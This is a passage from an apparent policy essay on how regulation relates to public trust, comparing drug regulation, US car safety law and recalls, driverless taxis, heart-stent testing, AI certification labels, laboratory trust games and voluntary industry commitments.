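People haven't clearly moved their trust from the agencies to doctors. Trust in doctors was already much higher and has stayed level, and the gap widened from about 15 points to about 27 only because trust in the agencies fell. Gallup's honesty ratings don't show a general gain for the medical professions either. According to EMARKETER's *Healthcare professionals top Gallup’s honesty and ethics poll amid broader industry frustrations*, doctors rose from 53% to 57% in a year, while pharmacists fell from 57% to 53%.

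When doctors and a federal agency disagree, however, most people side with the doctors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) asked whose advice people would be more likely to accept on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. Respondents chose the American Academy of Pediatrics over the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, by nearly four to one.

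People also trust an agency's staff more than the political appointees who run it. CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* reports that in the same February 2026 survey, 67% were confident in career scientists at the health agencies and 43% in the agencies' leaders. Career scientists review most of the evidence on new drugs, so many people may have lost faith in the FDA's leaders without losing faith in its approvals.

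Drug companies' positive rating rose from 20% to 28% between 2024 and 2025. Politics is a more likely cause than the FDA's loss of trust. Republicans' average rating of all 25 sectors in Gallup's list rose nine points in the same year, after their party won the White House.

The painkiller Tylenol is a better example of trust in firms. In autumn 2025 President Trump linked it to autism and urged pregnant women to avoid it. The share of people who reported negative news about the brand rose to five times its previous peak, but net trust fell by only 1.7 points, to +54.0, according to Morning Consult's *How Tylenol's Trust Survived a National Controversy* (2026). Morning Consult credits decades of good experience with the brand, an explanation that suits a company that sells brand research. Trust may also have held up because doctors told people the claim was weak, and the two explanations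 can't be separated. Either way, Americans didn't simply take the government's word on whether a medicine was safe.

People don't seem to have stopped taking medicines either. In KFF's polls, the share of adults taking a GLP-1 drug, the type that includes Ozempic and Wegovy, doubled from 6% in May 2024 to 12% in November 2025. Some people bought versions mixed by pharmacies, which the FDA doesn't review before sale. So demand for a drug that people badly want grew despite lower confidence in the regulator.

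Vaccines come closer to what the backstop view predicts. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* quotes KFF's president as saying that 85% of Americans trusted the CDC in 2020. By January 2026, only 47% trusted it on vaccines (KFF, 2026). Measles vaccination among children starting school fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. That drop is enough to make outbreaks more likely, but it is much smaller than the drop in trust. Schools usually require the vaccine, which limits how far parents can act on their doubts. Parents still have more room to refuse than a patient who is already ill, because their children are healthy.

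People will even act on unchecked information they don't trust. KFF cites a 2024 survey in which 78% of social media users thought the health information there was false or misleading, and more than a fifth had made a health decision based on it.

### What would count for and against the backstop view

On the backstop view, some people may keep taking drugs after they begin to doubt the regulator. In the earlier calculation, the buyer who thought 80% of untested products were good would keep buying approved ones even after deciding that the test caught only half of the bad ones. A large fall in confidence may therefore have no effect on sales until it reaches the point where many buyers stop at once.

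This makes the view hard to refute with national figures, but if it is right, falling confidence should affect the use of new drugs before old ones. A patient taking a 30-year-old blood pressure pill can rely on 30 years of other people's experience, while a patient taking a drug approved in 2026 has little to go on except the trials and the FDA's judgement of them. GLP-1 drugs don't resolve the question, because the agency approved Ozempic in 2017 and Wegovy in 2021, before confidence fell.

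If Democrats became slower than Republicans to take drugs approved since 2025, while both kept taking older drugs at the same rate, that would be good evidence for the backstop view. If both took the new drugs equally readily and for similar reasons, that would count against it. Researchers would need to compare patients with similar illnesses and insurance, since these also affect who gets a new drug.

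They would also need to ask doctors. Patients who trust their doctor may be relying on the FDA without thinking about it, because the doctor does. If doctors still trust the agency's decisions, public trust could fall a long way in polls without affecting prescriptions. Prescriptions would be more at risk if doctors began to doubt those decisions and told their patients to wait.

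## Cars: popular products, safety laws and recalls

Americans bought more than nine million new cars in 1965, a record at the time, and no federal agency could keep an unsafe one off the market. In 1966 Congress put the whole industry under safety rules. Cars are a closer match for today's technology than meat or medicines, because people liked them, used them every day and bought them from a few very large companies. Cars also harmed people who hadn't bought one, such as pedestrians.

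It is harder to establish whether people trusted the carmakers. In 1966 the pollster Louis Harris found that 55% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the people running major companies. That share had halved by 1971, but his question covered all big companies, not carmakers specifically. In a 1939 Gallup poll on road safety, as many as 95% wanted drunk drivers to lose their licences, but most of the measures listed restricted drivers rather than manufacturers. The encyclopedia article *Automobile Safety* lists widespread dissatisfaction with the industry and its "increasingly defective products" among the reasons politicians took up car safety. People probably thought better of their cars than of the firms that made them, just as many now think better of chatbots than of AI companies.

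### Driver error and the 1966 act

For decades carmakers had told the public that bad driving caused crashes, and they were largely right. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* cites a government study of 5,471 crashes that attributed about 95% to drivers or road conditions and only 2.4% to the vehicle.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, replied that the cause of a crash is a separate question from the cause of the deaths in it. A driver may skid into a tree through his own carelessness but die because the steering column goes into his chest, and engineers can make the column safer. "A civilized society should want to protect even the nut behind the wheel," he told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966.

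His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had come out the previous November. Its first chapter attacked the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car, but government tests published in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than its competitors. His argument about crash injuries has held up much better. It also explains why the market hadn't solved the problem, since most buyers would learn how a steering column behaved only in a crash. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956, and when Chevrolet outsold it, many in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. But Chevrolet outsold Ford in most years.

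In early 1966 GM had investigators search Nader's private life for something that would discredit him. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the subcommittee, called in GM's chief executive, James Roche, and in March Roche admitted the scheme and apologised. Nader was on every network's news that evening, according to a biographer quoted in Daugherty's History.com article. In 1970 GM paid him $425,000 to settle a lawsuit.

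The scandal was only one cause of the law. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) reports that Ribicoff had begun his hearings in March 1965, eight months before the book appeared. But the scandal let GM's critics, who had mostly questioned its engineering, question its honesty too. The House passed its bill by 371 votes to 0, and the final law was much stricter than President Johnson's original proposal, according to the University of Delaware Library. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. Robert Lutz, who worked for GM at the time, said fifty years later that he disliked both Nader and the book but that "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety".

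### Self-certification and recalls

The act gave the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the power to set standards for new cars, such as a limit on how far the steering column may move towards the driver in a crash. Under a system called self-certification, the carmaker decides whether a model passes and fixes a label to each car certifying that it meets every standard. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, but a carmaker doesn't need its approval before selling a model, as a drug company needs the FDA's, and answers for any mistakes afterwards. Self-certification differs from self-regulation because the government writes the rules and can punish a firm that breaks them.

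Most regulation therefore comes after the sale. Every quarter, companies send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. A company that finds a safety defect has five days to report it, and must then tell the owners and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can order a recall, but it usually negotiates one.

Recalls suit cars in one respect, because a mechanic can replace a bad part, while no one could undo the effects of thalidomide. But recalls depend on firms reporting their own failures. People at GM knew for about a decade of problems with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, but the company didn't recall the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. GM still sold more vehicles in the United States in 2014 than in 2013, so customers can't have punished it much. Fines have been a more visible penalty. Mashaw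 and Harfst report that carmakers paid more than $85 million for late reports between 2009 and 2014, and $470 million in 2015 for failures in reporting defects and recalls.

### From setting standards to ordering recalls

Congress expected to improve car safety mainly through standards and added recalls almost as an afterthought. *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst's 1990 history of NHTSA, found that the agency had largely abandoned standards in favour of recalls. It attributes this shift to the legal environment rather than to industry lobbying or a change in what the public needed.

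Carmakers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to obey it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence from real roads that a technology was practicable. NHTSA could hardly supply it, because it was trying to make companies adopt technologies that few cars yet had. Courts asked for much less in recall cases, where NHTSA had to show only that a safety part had failed more than a trivial number of times. It didn't have to prove the cause or show that anyone had been injured.

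Drivers turned against one of the safety standards. NHTSA wanted cars to protect people automatically, for example with airbags, but in 1972 a court rejected most of that rule because the crash test was flawed. The ruling left in place the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models, and the public hated it. Supporters estimated that it might save ten thousand lives a year, but Congress banned it, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same law doubled the fines for carmakers and made them pay for recall repairs. People who favour rules for companies may not accept rules that they notice every day, and polls on AI regulation seldom mention limits on users.

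Cary Coglianese, a law professor, disputes this history. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing plenty of rules, and that recalls hadn't increased after its defeats over standards or its victories over recalls. But by his own count, it issued an average of 49 final rule documents a year from 1967 to 1976 and 19 a year over the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that rules should be judged by how much they achieve. By NHTSA's estimates, seven standards that began in the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5% of the lives that its standards saved in 2002. New standards take years to show results because old cars stay on the road, but by 2002 rules from the 1980s had had plenty of time.

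NHTSA began issuing significant rules again around 2000, mostly to require features that manufacturers were already fitting. The early standards had also often followed the industry. NHTSA attributes 18 life-saving features to its passenger-car standards. Carmakers had introduced all 18 before the agency required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the rules took effect.

Nobody knows whether recalls are worth the money. Mashaw and Harfst put their cost at roughly $4 billion a year, including the damage to companies' share prices. The Department of Transportation at the time valued preventing a death at a little under $10 million, so recalls would need to prevent more than 400 deaths a year for the lives saved to justify the cost. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and defects caused less than 1% of crashes. If those crashes were as deadly as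 others, preventing all of them would save fewer than 350 people a year. This estimate leaves out injuries and the care firms take to avoid recalls, and that care may be the main benefit.

Congress has nevertheless strengthened the recall system repeatedly and never weakened it. Recalls are appealing because they put the blame on a company, cost the customer nothing and restrict no one's driving. Americans seem to want something similar for AI, since legal liability was the most popular measure in Anthropic's survey.

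### Whether safer cars made drivers careless

Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticised the 1962 drug law, published a study of car safety in 1975. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices that the government required, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy. Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and concluded that they had saved no lives overall. Deaths in cars had fallen somewhat, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen, as the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) recounts. He suggested that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash had less reason to avoid one, so they drove faster or less carefully.

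An example shows how much worse driving would have to become. Suppose that 100 people would die without the devices, 80 of them in cars and 20 outside.

| | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devices | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Devices, with no change in driving | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| Devices, with 20% more crashes | 76 | 24 | 100 |

If Peltzman was right, the rules should have increased deaths among people outside cars by about a fifth, enough for other researchers to detect. Motorcycles were also becoming more popular in those years, so some of the rise he found probably had nothing to do with how people drove cars.

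Later studies have mostly not found the effect. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and concluded that the rules had done a lot to reduce deaths, with little or no sign that drivers had offset them. The effects of state laws requiring seat belt use are easier to test because states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav) found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving.

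*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that analysis to 1983 through 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. In most estimates, deaths outside cars hardly changed. A few estimates showed an increase, including some that gave more weight to populous states, so a small increase is still possible.

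In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still believes that people respond to safety rules by taking more risks, and notes that his critics mainly dispute how much. The best example may be motor racing. The Fraser Institute cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock car series, in which compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but accidents per race increased. Racing drivers have much more to gain from taking risks than commuters do, however. Something similar could happen on a small scale with AI if users stopped checking a chatbot's answers once a public body had tested it.

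Safety technology also explains only about 28% of the fall in the death rate for people in cars and light trucks between 1960 and 2002. The rate fell from 4.61 to 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and NHTSA estimated that it would have fallen to 2.18 without the technology.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars had passed for years, partly because the agency relied heavily on tests that manufacturers ran themselves. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

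Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used the scandal to test whether one firm's dishonesty hurts others. They compared the change in American sales of other German makes, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, after the scandal with the change in sales of makes from other countries over the same period. The difference between the two changes is the effect of the scandal, provided nothing else affected only the German firms. They also modeled what buyers are willing to pay for, to estimate the lost goodwill in dollars. Buyers valued the other German firms' cars $2,057 less on average, and those firms' annual sales were 34.6% lower.

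The 34.6% is relative to what the firms would have sold without the scandal. BMW's American sales fell by just under 10% in 2016, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Buyers may have had good reason to be suspicious of these firms. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay American authorities about $1.5 billion to settle claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions.

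Honest carmakers therefore had a financial interest in someone catching Volkswagen earlier. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, advises firms that have long shared a reputation to plan for one another's scandals, and AI companies may need the same advice.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars add AI to a product that people have relied on for a century, and most people are still wary of them. In early 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA found that 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them and 61% would be afraid. Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans had become more open to driverless taxis by October 2026. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a driverless taxi service, between February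 and May. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi and most remained sceptical about safety. Britons are the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

Americans became more willing to consider using Waymo in 2026 while their impression of the brand got worse, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026). Chatbot use also rose as trust in chatbot brands fell. Ardary (2026), for FOX 26 Houston, reports that Texans in a June poll supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability for the companies.

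The federal standards were written when every car had a human driver, so they cover equipment such as brakes and airbags rather than how well software drives. NHTSA at first preferred non-binding guidance to new standards for the software, and hoped to back up the guidance with recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends the existing system as flexible enough to support both safety and innovation. Some states are stricter. California makes companies get permits before they test driverless cars or carry passengers in them, and in 2025 Texas passed a law requiring state authorisation. Driverless taxis in those states therefore face something closer to approval regulation than ordinary cars do.

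Accidents have damaged trust in the whole self-driving industry. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In AAA surveys, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, though only one company's car had killed a pedestrian. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and prosecutors charged the human safety driver but not the company. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

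In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, partly because of what the car did and partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software and later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

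Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. The company kept its service running and could correct the software without waiting for anyone to visit a garage, whereas owners of ordinary cars leave about a quarter of recalled vehicles unrepaired.

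## Whether regulation raises or lowers trust in firms

The food, drug and car laws all followed scandals, so we can't tell from their history how much the rules affected trust and how much the scandals did. On the backstop view, rules make people more willing to depend on firms. Others argue that control signals distrust and drives out goodwill. For example, a babysitter who finds a camera the parents have hidden may feel insulted and stop doing more than the minimum, and the parents will never learn whether she would have behaved well without it.

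Legal scholars disagree just as widely. Bratspies's *Regulatory Trust* cites positions ranging from "law cannot produce trust" to the claim that trust on the internet won't develop without law. Better evidence comes from cases where similar products, or similar people, faced different rules at the same time.

### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. The FDA requires manufacturers to show that a stent is effective as well as safe, which usually takes large randomised trials. In the European Union, manufacturers could choose among more than 70 private certifiers, which checked safety and basic performance. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to measure the value of the extra US testing.

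| Stents, 2004–2013 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Share with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

European doctors had far more stents to choose from than American doctors, and the stents that eventually reached America were available in Europe ten months earlier on average. But European doctors also knew less about the stents they were implanting.

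Some stents on sale in Europe were also in American trials, and cardiologists heard the interim results at conferences. If doctors value such evidence, they should use these stents more as the results come in. Grennan and Town tested this using monthly purchases by 788 hospitals in the United States and five European countries. Over a stent's first two years in Europe, its use relative to the number of patients who got no stent grew about 2.7-fold if it was in an American trial and about 1.6-fold if it wasn't. The spread in use between stents of the same age also fell by more than half for those in trials and by about 15% for the others, which suggests doctors were becoming surer which stents were good.

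This comparison alone is not conclusive, because the margin of error on the difference between the two groups includes zero. But Grennan and Town have other evidence. They found no sign of such learning for the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which face similar rules on both continents. Stents that started with similar levels of use showed the same pattern as the full sample.

Testing can also lower trust, as it did with a stent called CoStar. Johnson & Johnson bought the technology after promising results in small studies. In the large American trial, CoStar then worked less well than existing stents, and its use in Europe collapsed. Before the trial, the company evidently hadn't known how good its own product was either.

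European doctors' use of a stent didn't jump when an American trial ended or when the FDA approved it. The doctors responded to the evidence as it came out, and FDA approval seems to have added little. The FDA's reputation probably matters more to people who can't read a trial report, and nearly all AI users are in that position.

Grennan and Town then estimated the best amount of testing, weighing better information against delay and lost choice. They found that the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers was greatest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, a length statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Europe could have gained 3% to 7% by requiring more testing. It also benefited from stricter American testing, and would have lost 6.4% if the United States had cut its testing to the European level.

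Doctors learned almost nothing about stents from using them, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what later happened to the patient. This weakens Peltzman's criticism of the 1962 drug law, because he assumed that doctors discover what works. The public will learn just as little about chatbots' medical advice from years of use unless someone records what happens to the people who follow it.

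Both regions required safety checks, so the study measures only the value of extra tests of effectiveness. It also leaves out any effect on early research. Purchases show that doctors were willing to use a stent, but not whether they trusted the firm that made it.

### Safeguards and trust in AI

The largest body of evidence on AI itself is a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. People who thought the safeguards adequate trusted AI systems much more (a correlation of 0.67) and had more confidence in organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest (0.51).

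Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI systems. The strongest predictor was the "institutional pathway", with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. The four predictors together explained 79% of the variation in trust, which is unusually high for survey attitudes.

This supports the backstop view less strongly than it first appears, because the institutional measure combines belief in the safeguards with confidence that technology firms, governments and others will use AI in the public's interest. People who trust the organisations behind AI would be expected to trust AI too. One of the four questions about safeguards was whether there were enough to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it. Generally optimistic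 people would say yes to all of these questions, whatever the law required.

The answers also have little to do with actual laws. Of the respondents, 83% weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought the safeguards adequate, so at least 26% must have done so without knowing of any such rules. India has no general AI law, yet 73% of Indians thought the safeguards adequate, compared with 23% of Finns, who live under the European Union's AI Act. In Germany the share fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, although the EU adopted the act between the two surveys. Most of the act's requirements had not yet taken effect, so this isn't a fair test of whether the law works. It does suggest that passing a law isn't enough to reassure people, and public argument over a law may even draw attention to the dangers.

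In the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in 2022, people on average thought the safeguards were no better or worse than before, but trust in AI fell in most of those countries. Something other than the safeguards must have lowered it.

People say rules would reassure them. Gillespie and colleagues report that 84% would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use, and 74% if an independent third party vouched for it. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* cites a 2024 British survey in which 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points in about two years. These are only people's predictions about themselves, but experiments can test what they do when shown a safeguard.

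### Certification labels on AI systems

In three experiments, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Black Boxes*) had people read about AI systems with or without a label certifying the systems as trustworthy. The label strengthened people's belief that the system was competent, their emotional trust in it and their intention to use it. A label that listed the principles behind the certificate had a larger effect than a plain one. The effects appeared whether the decision was important or trivial.

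The first of these experiments had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. Two-thirds lived in Germany and most had a degree. The experiment also relied on what participants said they would do, which is weaker evidence than what hospitals buy. But the researchers randomly chose who saw the label, so participants' general optimism can't explain the difference, though it might in the Melbourne survey.

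Other experiments have had mixed results. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could settle worries about privacy better than worries about performance. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence that labels increased trust. They suggested that labels help most with systems that people already find moderately trustworthy, and do little at either extreme.

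In the earlier calculation about testing, buyers with moderate trust also gained the most. If the same is true of labels, certification will do the least for the people who distrust AI companies most.

In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. A certified firm may therefore take customers from uncertified competitors, even those whose products are just as good. If certification is expensive, large AI companies could gain an advantage over small ones, as critics of meat inspection say the large packers did.

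### Contracts and the hidden costs of control

The evidence for the opposing view comes mainly from laboratory games. In 2002 Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published experiments on whether binding contracts help people trust each other. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes one of them. One player received $8 and could keep it or hand it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money evenly, giving each $12, or keep $20 and leave the first player with $4. The first player could therefore expect to gain by handing the money over only if they thought an even split was more likely than not.

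Some pairs played four rounds without a contract. In the other pairs, the first player heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and then, after two rounds, that the partner had rejected it. All of these first players handed over the money while the contract lasted, but only about 40% did once it was gone. Among first players who never had a contract, about 86% handed over the money at the start, and there was no such drop in the third round.

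Malhotra and Murnighan argue that people with a contract credited it for their partner's good behaviour, so they learned nothing about the partner. That may be right, but the partner's decision to reject the contract was also a warning, because someone who has just refused to promise a fair split probably isn't planning one. The fall to 40% therefore reflects both a failure to build trust and a sensible response to the partner's refusal. An AI company that campaigned to repeal a safety rule might give the public a similar warning.

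The experiment is consistent with the backstop view, which also predicts full trust under a contract and a sharp fall without one. But it is evidence against the hope that years of regulation will teach people to trust the firms themselves. Robbins (2016) reconciles the two schools in a similar way, arguing that constraints raise trust only to the extent that people attribute good behaviour to the situation. American drug companies fit this pattern, since most people take their products but think badly of the industry. Patients may credit regulators and doctors, though prices also hurt the companies' reputation.

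Control can also make people behave worse. In Kosfeld and Falk's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player, the agent, had 120 points and could pass any number to a second player, the principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum, at a level fixed by the experimenters, or leave the agent free. The experimenters asked each agent how much they would pass in both cases.

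| Minimum the principal could set | Average passed if left free | Average passed under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Selfish agents pass nothing when they are free to choose, so a minimum gets more out of them. But most agents weren't selfish, and most passed less when the principal imposed a minimum. The lowest minimum did the most damage, because generous agents resented it and selfish ones passed only five points. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

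Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment with 476 people in 2012 and got much weaker results. Control still reduced goodwill somewhat, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from forcing selfish people to contribute. The effect is probably real, but it is smaller than the original experiment found.

### From two people to firms and the public

In the Kosfeld and Falk game, the agents resented a decision that one person had made about them. When the experimenters imposed the minimum instead, the agents passed more than when the principal had chosen it. A law that covers every AI company resembles that version, because it isn't a judgment about any particular company. *Can trust flourish where institutionalized distrust reigns?* (2014) makes a similar point about large companies in Austria and Germany, which have a supervisory board separate from the managers. Directors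 can trust each other personally within a structure designed on the assumption that some of them might cheat. The chapter adds that relying on personal trust alone can lead to complicity and corruption.

Regulation also cannot drive out goodwill that firms don't have. Europe did not require stent manufacturers to run large trials, and 80% of stents reached the market without a published trial. Manufacturers were free to test more than the law required, but few did, so a rule requiring better trials would have displaced very little voluntary effort.

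People inside firms can still feel insulted by regulation. In a study of Australian nursing homes in the 1990s, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found that compliance improved more where managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. At an AI company, engineers who care about safety might do less of their own testing if a regulator's checklist took up their time and implied they would otherwise cheat. But this is a reason to inspect firms carefully rather than not at all.

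Malhotra and Murnighan's result carries over better, since it concerns what an observer can learn. But their players saw after every round whether the money came back. Chatbot users can similarly see how well a company's product works, but not how the company handles their data. A rule about coding ability might therefore lead users to credit the rule for good work they would otherwise have credited to the company. A rule about data wouldn't have this effect, because users have no record of good behaviour to credit to the company in the first place. Regulation therefore does least harm to trust where users can't check a company's behaviour themselves, which is also where they most need regulation.

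Research on contracts between companies is more favourable to control than the laboratory games. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes work by Todd Zenger and Laura Poppo, who found that formal contracts support trust between business partners rather than replace it. Another possible explanation is that partners who already trust each other find it easier to agree on detailed contracts. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, separates the parts of a contract that control a partner from those that coordinate the work, because the two can affect trust differently. A rule that tells AI companies how to report a dangerous fault partly controls and partly coordinates, and companies may resent it less than a rule that only threatens fines.

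Neither body of research measures what the public would think of an AI company after ten years of strict regulation. The experiments last about an hour, and Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people when few AI rules were in force.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask how to increase trust. The investors who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, an American financier who ran a huge fraud, already trusted him, and trusting him more would have made their losses worse. By this argument, a firm or government should try to be trustworthy and give people evidence that they can check.

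A poll on trust can't show which of these aims a labelling scheme has achieved. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI products are good and 20 are bad, and that without labels people trust half of the good ones and half of the bad ones. A worthless scheme then labels all 100, and people trust 80% of the labelled products. Suppose instead that a real test labels 76 of the good products and two of the bad ones. People again trust 80% of the labelled products but, as de Almeida and colleagues' results suggest, become warier of the rest, trusting only 20% of them.

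| Scheme | Good products people trust | Bad products people trust | Total they trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Worthless label on everything | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Label after a real test | 62 | 5 | 67 |

The worthless scheme scores higher in the poll, but it misleads people about three times as often as the real test. Certificates invented for an experiment can raise trust without making any product safer, so the rise can't show that certification is worth having. The European reaction to the CoStar stent is better evidence, because testing led doctors to abandon a product that didn't deserve their trust.

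Much of the reassurance people reported in the Melbourne survey is mere confidence by O'Neill's standard. At least three in five of the people who thought AI safeguards were adequate weren't aware of any. This group may be right, but they have no grounds for their view and would probably feel just as safe if the safeguards disappeared.

O'Neill has reservations about regulation, however. She complained that targets and paperwork push professionals such as doctors and teachers to satisfy auditors instead of the people they serve, and compared constant checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. She wanted experts to judge the substance of the work. AI companies could face the same problem if regulators counted the tests each company ran instead of asking whether those tests could find anything dangerous.

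According to *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act aims to make AI trustworthy but has no explicit goal for human trust. O'Neill's argument suggests this is the right priority, provided people can find out which systems meet the standard. *Trust AI regulation?* (2026) uses game theory to model users, AI developers and regulators, and concludes that effective regulation depends on discerning users. If users trust AI only when its regulator does a good job, a lax regulator drives them away, so developers have a reason to want a competent regulator. If users trust any system with an official label, neither the developers nor the regulator loses anything when the tests are poor.

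## Whether voluntary commitments can take the place of law

A company can publish its safety tests or let outsiders inspect its work without a law requiring it, and AI companies have made many such promises. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main ones: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023; their own safety policies; and a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. If these promises satisfied the people who want regulation, companies could win acceptance without a new law.

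### Modest promises and support for strict rules

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this on environmental rules in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, is not the Malhotra who ran the contract experiments.) They studied three groups that often press for such rules: voters, government officials, and activists, whom they reached with help from the conservation group Audubon.

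In Malhotra (2019), researchers first asked people how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described what companies might do instead, which was to make their containers from either 70% or 30% recycled material, with either all or half of the companies taking part. Finally, they asked about the ban again. They also simulated how often the side that wanted strict rules would prevail.

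| What companies did | How often the side wanting strict rules prevailed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| All of them took a modest step | 16% |
| All of them took a large step | 4% |

The modest step achieved 52 points and the large one 64, so the modest step brought about four-fifths of the political benefit. Schemes that only half the companies joined had much less effect. Malhotra suggests that people see a scheme as a substitute for law only when the whole industry takes part. He concludes that industry-wide greenwashing (exaggerated claims about helping the environment) may work.

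But the respondents weren't necessarily fooled, since the researchers had told them how big each step was. Suppose an industry does 100 units of harm a year, and a ban would prevent 80 of them at a cost to the public equal to 60 units, for a net benefit of 20. If the companies prevent 30 units themselves at a cost of 5, people are 25 better off without any law. Adding the ban would then prevent only 50 more units at an extra cost of 55, so people would be right to drop it, even though 70 units of harm remain.

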